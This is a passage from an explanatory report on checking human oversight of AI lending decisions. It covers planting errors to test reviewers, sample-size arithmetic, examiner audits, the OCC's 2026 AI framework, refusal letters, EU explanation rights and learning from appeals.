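| Income has lost a zero | Refuse | Payslip |
| Severance payment recorded as no income | Refuse | Severance agreement |
| Insolvency flag belongs to a namesake | Refuse | Date of birth in the register |
| Living expenses replaced with zero | Approve | Application form |
| A debt is missing from the list | Approve | Regular payments in the bank statements |

The analysts run the altered file through the model to confirm that its recommendation changes. The errors should vary in size, because large ones are easier to find and a test that uses only those will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and detected 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

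Some of the errors used to test reviewers should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Seven errors went unnoticed by every reviewer, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting something from the paper. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of each.

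The analysts should leave out errors that no document in the file could reveal, such as the model's mistake about the engineer's short credit history. These errors test the model, and the reviewer would miss them every time.

Planted files go into the normal queue, and the lender should tell staff that it plants them, but not when. Software has to intercept the decision on each planted file before it triggers a letter or a credit bureau query, and remove the file from the dashboard figures. Reviewers should also get a second batch of similar files and be explicitly told to look for errors. If they catch 40% of the errors in normal work and 75% when told to look, they have the skill but lack the time or attention. If the rate stays at 40%, reminding them to concentrate won't help.

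Planted cases cover only the errors someone thought of, so the lender also has **a sample of live cases reviewed without the AI's answer**. Suppose one reviewer decides 400 files blind, and another decides the same 400 with the recommendation on screen. A senior panel settles every case in which either of them departs from the AI, without knowing who decided what:

| | Departed from the AI | Rightly | Wrongly |
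|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reviewer | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Reviewer who saw the AI's answer | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Seeing the AI's recommendation led reviewers to make up to 17 fewer corrections, which is a sign of automation bias. It also prevented 31 mistakes, so the lender would be wrong to hide the recommendation from everyone. Instead, it could send cases where a blind reviewer disagrees with the AI to a second person, like the tiebreaker described earlier.

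The next step is to **assign review at random**. The software sends half of the eligible cases to a reviewer and lets the AI decide the other half. Where a person must look at every case, the lender can compare a normal review with a longer one. The lender should then compare profit, defaults and upheld complaints for all the applications in each group, not only the default rate of approved loans.

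Of these methods, only random assignment measures what review achieves in practice, including its effect on errors nobody anticipated. But it is slow, because the lender needs about 5,300 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 4% to 3%, and must then wait a year or two for the outcomes.

Meanwhile, it should follow up the overrides by checking repayment records for the loans that reviewers approved against the AI's advice. Refused applications have no repayment records, so the panel has to decide a sample of those files again.

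Finally, the lender **gives reviewers the results**, preferably within days and with the document that contained the answer, because ordinary lending gives them almost no feedback.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 200 planted errors, a detection rate *p* of 40%. Another 200 cases would give a slightly different result by chance. For *n* cases, the usual 95% interval is approximately

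*p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)*

If reviewers catch 80 of 200 errors, the catch rate is 40%, plus or minus 7 points, or roughly 33% to 47%. If they catch 8 of 20, the rate is still 40%, but the margin grows to about 20 points either side, so the reviewers could be quite good or nearly useless. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors, so narrowing it from 7 points to 3.5 would take 800.

The formula assumes each result is independent. If five reviewers all see the same 40 errors, the lender has 200 results but learns much less about errors in general than it would from 200 different errors, because one hard-to-find debt can produce five misses.

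Results for single reviewers are even less certain. If the 200 cases are all different and each of the five reviewers gets 40, each reviewer's score has a margin of error of about 15 points. Even if all five were equally good, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 18 points, so a manager who dismisses the lowest scorer after one round may be dismissing someone who was just unlucky.

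Two hundred cases a quarter add less than one a day to each reviewer's work. Preparing them takes longer, and at an hour each would take one analyst about six weeks, although the lender can reuse good cases with new names and figures.

The lender must also measure the false override rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Small samples are an even bigger problem for this rate. Review reduced total errors in the earlier example, where the AI is wrong 5% of the time, only if the false override rate stayed below about 2.1%. Suppose reviewers change four of 200 correct decisions, or 2%. The interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the test doesn't show whether review helps or hurts. If they change 20 of 2,000, or 1%, the interval is about 0.6% to 1.5%, and the lender can be fairly confident that review helps.

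The panel can use live cases for this instead of preparing 2,000 extra files, because most live decisions are already right. It only needs to examine the ones that reviewers changed. If reviewers override 60 of 2,000 live cases, the panel reads those 60 files and counts how many of the changes were mistakes.

### What to change when the test fails

The pattern of the misses usually points to a remedy:

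| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch far more when asked to look for errors | Too little time or attention | Refer fewer cases, drop volume targets |
| They miss errors even when asked to look | Skill or screen design | Train on the missed cases, show each figure next to its document |
| They notice errors but leave the decision as it is | No authority, or fear of blame | Let them change it, check agreements as strictly as overrides |
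| They miss debts that are not on the list | Nothing prompts a search | Have software compare regular payments with known debts |
| They change too many right decisions | Hunches | Require a document or a verified fact for each override |

To spot the third pattern, the lender has to record what reviewers noticed separately from what they did. In *EduPanel*, experts clearly disagreed more with planted errors than with correct outputs, but they revised their own ratings at similarly low rates, in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

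Sometimes the problem is how the reviewer's job is designed. Faas and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI need to contribute something meaningful, exchange views with colleagues, and have work that stimulates without overloading them. A lender could have reviewers spend part of the week talking to applicants or deciding difficult cases from scratch, which would also maintain their skills.

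After a change, the lender should repeat the test with new cases. Detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% with reasonable certainty takes about 385 planted errors both before and after the change. With 200 each time, the test would probably detect only an improvement of about 14 points or more. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. An update to the model, a new application form or several new reviewers would each be a good reason to repeat the test.

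If reviewers keep missing one type of error, the lender should stop relying on them to catch it. Software that compares income with payslips will find a missing zero whenever it can read the payslip. Where no such check exists, the lender can have people decide those cases without the AI's recommendation.

### Whether planted cases are a fair test

Planted errors may not look like real ones. Airports have long inserted pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags to keep screeners alert and measure how well they detect threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from one European airport and judged 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and some were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

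Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still works. Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the airport's average hit rate of 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons screeners would find. But screeners who do well on planted images also do better on a separate certification test, so the scores are useful for comparing screeners. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

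A lender can likewise treat its detection rate on planted errors as optimistic, provided those errors are no subtler than real ones. It can make them more realistic by copying errors from upheld complaints and past corrections, and it can compare the detection rate with how often reviewers caught real faults. Suppose it discovers that the system misread parental leave in 60 files that reviewers had already checked. If the reviewers had corrected nine of them, their real detection rate for that fault was 15%, and a rate of 40% on planted errors was too high.

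The other objection is that **reviewers learn to recognise the planted files**. A made-up applicant may have a suspiciously short account history or a round-number salary. Airport screeners also recognise some planted images, and Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could search for flaws in the image instead of weapons. A lender can test for this by showing reviewers 50 finished files, half of them planted, and asking which are planted. Guessing would get about 25 right, and would get 33 or more only about one time in 60. A score that high would mean that the planted files need to be more realistic.

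Planted cases teach reviewers what kinds of error to look for, which is mostly a benefit. Reviewers who start comparing every income figure with the payslip will also catch real mistakes. But they may check only for the kinds of error the lender tends to plant, so the lender should change these from one round to the next.

Planted cases also change how reviewers behave, so the test is more like normal work if the lender runs it continuously than if it runs it once. In a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the ordinary images but increased their share among the images with feedback from 20% to 50%. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images too, but raised more false alarms.

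For a lender, the extra false overrides may outweigh the extra errors caught. Suppose planting errors regularly raises the detection rate from 40% to 55% and the false override rate from 1% to 2%. If the AI gets 5% of 10,000 decisions wrong, reviewers would correct 275 errors instead of 200 but add 190 instead of 95, so the net benefit would fall from 105 to 85. The lender could plant fewer errors, or include more correct files in the feedback so that reviewers also learn when they should have left the AI's decision alone.

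## What bank examiners and customers can check

A lender can get good evidence about its own oversight by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. Outsiders have to rely on what the lender recorded. Examiners can demand internal documents and choose which files to open, while a customer who is turned down usually gets a letter listing a few reasons.

### What an examiner can reconstruct

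Suppose an examiner picks a refusal from 14 months ago. The log contains the applicant's data, the model version, an estimated default risk of 11% and a cut-off of 9%. The examiner asks staff to run the same version on the stored data, and it gives 11% again, so the log is right about the model's part in the decision. The log also shows that the reviewer had the file open for 40 seconds, opened no documents and agreed with the refusal. The examiner can therefore tell that the reviewer did not compare the income with the payslip, although no record can show what the reviewer was thinking.

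To judge the reviewer fairly, the examiner also needs to know what the reviewer saw on the screen. The lender should therefore store the reasons it displayed, because recalculating the bar chart of reasons later may produce different bars. The calculation compares the applicant with a set of past applicants, and that set may have changed.

| Record | What an examiner can check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
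| Model inventory | Which systems affect lending and who owns them | The decision log names a system that the inventory lacks |
| Decision log | Whether the same data, version and cut-off give the same result | Later corrections have replaced the original data |
| Override record | Who changed a decision, when and why | The same reason, word for word, in hundreds of files |
| Test results | How many errors reviewers caught and how many right decisions they changed | Percentages without the number of cases |
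| Incident reports | When a fault began, who found it and whom it affected | The lender fixed the fault but reopened no past decisions |

Staff can make mistakes or leave systems out when they fill in an inventory, so the examiner should compare it with the decision log. If the log shows that 14 systems contributed to last year's decisions but the inventory lists only 11, nobody may be overseeing the other three, which might include a spreadsheet, a purchased fraud score or a language model that summarises applications.

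Test results can mislead even when they are true. "Reviewers caught 90% of planted errors" could mean they caught nine when only ten were planted, and with so few cases the real detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The examiner should ask how many errors were planted, and should also ask for a list of every test the lender ran, in case it reported only the best.

The most useful entry in an incident report may be who found the fault. If customers found 12 of the last 15 faults, the lender's dashboard and reviewers are not working well, even if staff fixed each one quickly.

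Examiners cannot read every file. A random sample of 60 refusals has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty file if the fault affects 5% of refusals, but only a 26% chance if it affects 0.5%. To find rare faults, examiners do better to request every refusal with a suspicious feature, such as a recorded income of zero.

The lender may also have deleted the evidence. Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the consumer the decision. Lenders may wait up to 24 months to learn whether a loan was a mistake, which leaves about a month to investigate. The EU's AI Act will require lenders to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is far too short to compare decisions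 with repayments. A lender that wants to learn from its errors should keep the full record for several years, as Earnest now must, within the limits of data-protection law.

### What is missing when a vendor supplies the model

A lender that buys credit scores from a vendor may store only the scores. To reconstruct a decision, it would also need the data the vendor added, such as a fraud flag from another database, and the version of the model that produced the score. The vendor may have both, but it may delete them on its own schedule or refuse to release them on the grounds that they are trade secrets.

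The vendor's test results can also be incomplete. A report that the model works well on two million applicants from 40 lenders doesn't show how well it works on one lender's customers, who may be mostly farmers. The vendor also has no results on whether that lender's reviewers catch the model's errors, because only the lender can test that. A vendor that discovers at another bank that its model misreads self-employed income may tell only that bank.

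A lender can detect unannounced changes without the vendor's help by sending it the same 500 made-up applications every month and comparing the scores. If a score changes, the vendor has changed the model or its data. This works for models that always give the same answer to the same input. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the lender would have to send each application several times and look for a shift in the average.

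These gaps are a problem for the lender as well as the examiner. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's judges noted that a bank cannot explain a score it did not calculate. The letter to the customer must still give the right reasons.

### The framework the OCC gave its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), with a framework for examining how banks use AI, which it calls "super intelligence" throughout. The agency said this was the first guidance of its kind for examiners, Reuters reported (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*).

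The framework covers AI in everyday banking, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. But the OCC notes in a footnote that the April 2026 guidance on model risk applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". An examiner reviewing an ordinary credit score would therefore start with the April guidance, and would need the new framework mainly for systems like the agent that prepared the bakery's credit memo.

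It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to the bakery's agent:

| Pillar | What it covers | What an examiner could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may carry out | May the agent send an offer, or only draft one? |
| Risk | The consequences if its output is not fit for purpose | What happens to a business that borrows too much? |
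| Control | Ways to prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Who approves the memo, and which databases can the agent search? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Who would notice that it searches only company names? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Can staff write memos by hand while the agent is off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | How many missing debts did reviewers find in tests? |

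Two of the pillars cover human involvement. Under Control, a person can stop a single bad action, and under Oversight, a person watches the system as a whole. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, how closely people are involved may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily the bank can reverse an action and how many actions there are. The definitions of human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop cover a person's position and powers but not how many errors the person catches, so an examiner has to look for evidence of that under testing.

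The framework also gives an example of how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much power to act the bank has given the system. How advanced the technology is matters less, so an old scorecard that rejects applicants on its own can belong in a strict tier. Other factors include how sensitive the data are, how well people can explain the output, what permissions the system has and which other systems depend on it.

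Counting human oversight when classifying an agent creates a loophole. A bank might place an agent in a lower tier, with lighter testing, because an officer must approve every memo it writes. If the officer approves them all unread, the agent is in effect making the decisions, but the bank tests it less than it would have without the officer. Before accepting the lower tier, an examiner should ask how often officers changed a memo and how many planted errors they caught.

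A statement about human review can reveal little about what the reviewer did. For example, the OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but readers can't tell from this how much that person changed.

### What the framework can and cannot make banks do

None of this creates obligations for banks. The OCC does not expect them to use the document to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), a digest of the agency's releases. Morrison Foerster's summary describes nearly every control as something a bank "may" do. Still, Schroeder notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely because they would rather not argue with an examiner.

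Examiners have limited means to insist on human review. Under OCC regulations, reprinted by the website CustomsMobile, they will not formally criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance. A criticism has to concern specific practices or conditions that could, for example, weaken the bank, harm consumers or break the law. An examiner who finds that reviewers never override a decision therefore also needs files in which the lack of review hurt somebody, and whether they can find any depends on the bank's records.

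In August 2026 the OCC also revised its policies on formal criticisms and enforcement to concentrate on issues that materially affect a bank's safety or its compliance with the law. The agency may now take enforcement action against a large bank for practices it would tolerate at a small one, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticizing banks, and warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI. The warning was mainly about cyberattacks, but a higher threshold would also make it harder for regulators to act on wrong refusals, because these pose little threat to a bank's finances.

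Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's AI framework for banks on 23 November (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It said the framework does not address the risk that AI refuses creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, which leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. It also said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

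The objection about **unexplained refusals** is partly right. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework lists explainability as a risk factor and acknowledges that AI's complexity can make an outcome harder to explain. That is much weaker than telling examiners to compare the reasons in a sample of refusal letters with the model's real ones. But lenders already have a legal duty to give reasons. Better Markets (2026) made this point itself in an August submission to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, asking regulators to enforce the existing law and reject complexity as an excuse. Most automated refusals come from conventional scoring models, which fall mainly under the April guidance, so a better framework for AI agents would not cover them.

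According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework, the board and senior management "may" name accountable executives and receive information on important uses of AI. Better Markets wants **board responsibility** to be a principle rather than an option. The difference matters more because the April guidance had already dropped its explicit expectations about boards, so neither document firmly makes the board and senior management responsible.

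The complaint about inconsistency has some basis too. The OCC instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. Yet one component suggests that the board may set one. A bank can follow both because the limit is allowed but not required, but an examiner could easily be unsure whether to expect one.

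The OCC says it chose a flexible document because the technology is changing fast, banks differ in size and risk, and AI mostly alters risks they already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. It calls the framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. The agency also wants to encourage innovation through a "technology-neutral approach", according to Newsroom America. Others in US bank regulation shared the worry about speed. According to The Daily Record (2026), three sources said in June that formal guidance could quickly become outdated.

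This is a good argument against prescribing how to test an AI agent, because next year's agents may need different tests, but it gives little reason not to check refusal letters. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, through several generations of scoring technology. The broader Better Markets report from the same month called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, a requirement that also would not depend on how the AI works.

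### State examiners and Singapore

The OCC oversees national banks, but state agencies oversee about 79% of US banks by number, most of them small. On 16 September 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when examining banks' AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The guide also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*), and it came out seven weeks before the OCC's framework.

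State oversight of AI may matter more to borrowers than the number of small banks suggests. The CSBS notes that state agencies are also the main regulators of nonbank lenders, and PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) includes fintech companies among the firms it concerns. The OCC may never examine an online lender whose software refuses applicants within seconds.

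A published list of questions lets a small bank prepare without hiring a consultant, but it also makes it possible to prepare only the paperwork. Examiners can guard against this by choosing the files themselves on the day of the examination and asking a reviewer to go through one aloud.

Examiners also need to know enough about AI to understand the answers they get. According to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*, a partnership formed by the US Treasury produced a glossary of AI terms partly for examiners, because they are still learning. The OCC's framework also has a glossary.

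Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, started with inspections instead. It reviewed how selected banks managed their AI in 2024, published the practices it had observed that December, and proposed guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. The banks generally ranked their AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it, including how much a person was involved. These criteria resemble the OCC's, except that complexity counts for more. Starting with inspections lets banks see what their peers actually do, but the regulator can only observe practices that the inspected banks already use. If none of them plants errors to test its human reviewers, the regulator will not observe that practice.

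### What a refusal letter reveals in the United States

A US lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an **adverse action notice** that either gives the specific main reasons or says that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the credit bureau and explain the applicant's right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

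The reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, but they can be very short. The official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A letter to the nurse whose income was recorded with a missing zero could therefore give only "income" as the reason. She knows she earns €3,100 a month, so she may conclude that the bank wants richer customers and give up. If the letter showed "recorded monthly income: €310", she would see the mistake and call the bank the same day.

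Lenders could fix this cheaply by printing the recorded figure next to each reason. Applicants know their own income, debts and family circumstances better than any reviewer, and they can check the figures at no cost to the lender. The lender would have to leave out figures that reveal something about another person or help fraudsters, but income and length of employment seldom do either.

A clearer letter would not have helped the engineer with the short credit history. The reason "Credit history: seven months" is true, but applicants can't see that the model overstates the risk of people like them. Better Markets argues that AI discriminates largely through neutral-looking data, and often only a comparison of outcomes between groups will expose this. The lender's supervisor and the examiner should make that comparison.

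### The right to an explanation in the EU

European customers can demand more, largely because of a court case about a phone contract. An operator refused a customer in Austria, known as CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it cited trade secrecy.

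The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that when a decision is automated, the GDPR entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that a firm could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

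That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation. If the bank told the nurse, "With a monthly income of €1,500 instead of €310, we would have approved the loan," she would see the mistake at once. The GDPR also entitles her to a copy of the data the bank holds about her, which would include the wrong income, whether or not the decision was automated.

The court also limited the trade-secret defence. A firm that considers part of the explanation secret must show it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. This lets an outsider check the claim of secrecy, but a customer who has lost a €10 phone contract will rarely take the dispute to either body.

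This right applies to automated decisions, so a lender might try to avoid it by saying that a person reviewed the decision. If the reviewer only signs, the decision is still automated in substance. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive largely prevents this for consumer loans, because it entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of the assessment whenever automated processing plays a part. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision and the decision's main elements. It will probably help borrowers only from December 2027, when the rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

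### What appeals and complaints reveal

In April 2011, Britain's largest banks set up a process for small businesses to appeal loan refusals. Businesses made about 2,200 appeals in the first year, and the banks overturned about 40% of those refusals, according to Russel Griggs, who reviewed the process independently. The banks used both scoring systems and staff, so the figure does not separate software errors from staff errors.

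A second look changed 40% of the appealed refusals, which the banks had considered final. That doesn't mean 40% of all refusals were wrong, because people appeal when they think they have a good case, and many bring new information or accept a smaller loan.

In a study the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with help. About one in five had at least one error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it. About one in 20 moved into a better risk category as a result, which could have got them a cheaper loan. A reviewer who compares the application with the credit report would miss these errors because the report itself is wrong.

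To learn from successful appeals, a lender should work out why its own review missed each error. Suppose it has 50 in a quarter:

| Why the original decision was wrong | Appeals | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence was in the file, but the reviewer overlooked it | 20 | Reviewers' time, training or screen |
| The form never asked for the fact | 18 | The form |
| The credit bureau's data were wrong | 8 | The data, and the bureau's other reports |
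| The appeal reviewer weighed the same facts differently | 4 | Possibly nothing |

Only the first 20 are failures by reviewers. Each case may also help the lender find similar ones. If the man with the severance payment had appealed, the lender could have searched for other refused applicants with no recorded income and a large recent deposit, and helped people who had never complained.

Appeals can even help estimate how many wrong refusals nobody has found. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose an internal team re-examines a random part of the quarter's refusals and finds 120 that were wrong, while appeals reveal 50, and 15 cases are on both lists. The estimated total is

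*N ≈ (120 × 50)/15 = 400*

Together the two lists contain 155 different cases, so about 245 wrong refusals remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that an error found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. But both methods will find obvious mistakes more easily, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate is also imprecise because only 15 cases appear on both lists.

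A low success rate for appeals may mean that the original decisions were good, or that the lender just reran the same data through the same model, which will give the same answer. An examiner can tell which by checking whether the person who handled the appeal opened new documents and had the authority to approve the loan. That person should also not be the original reviewer, who has a reason to defend the first decision.

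Appeals can also widen a gap between groups. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 men and 100 women, 20 of the men and 10 of the women appeal, and 80% of appeals succeed. The lender then corrects 16 errors for men and 8 for women, even though it treated every appeal alike. A supervisor who tracks each group's appeal rate can spot this, and the lender can then make its refusal letters clearer or review some refusals that nobody appealed.

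Customers hardly ever appeal against an approval, so mistaken approvals surface later, as complaints from borrowers who could not afford the loan. Such complaints are common at Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The lender can trace a complaint back as it would an appeal, and check whether the payslip or bank statements already showed that the borrower couldn't repay.
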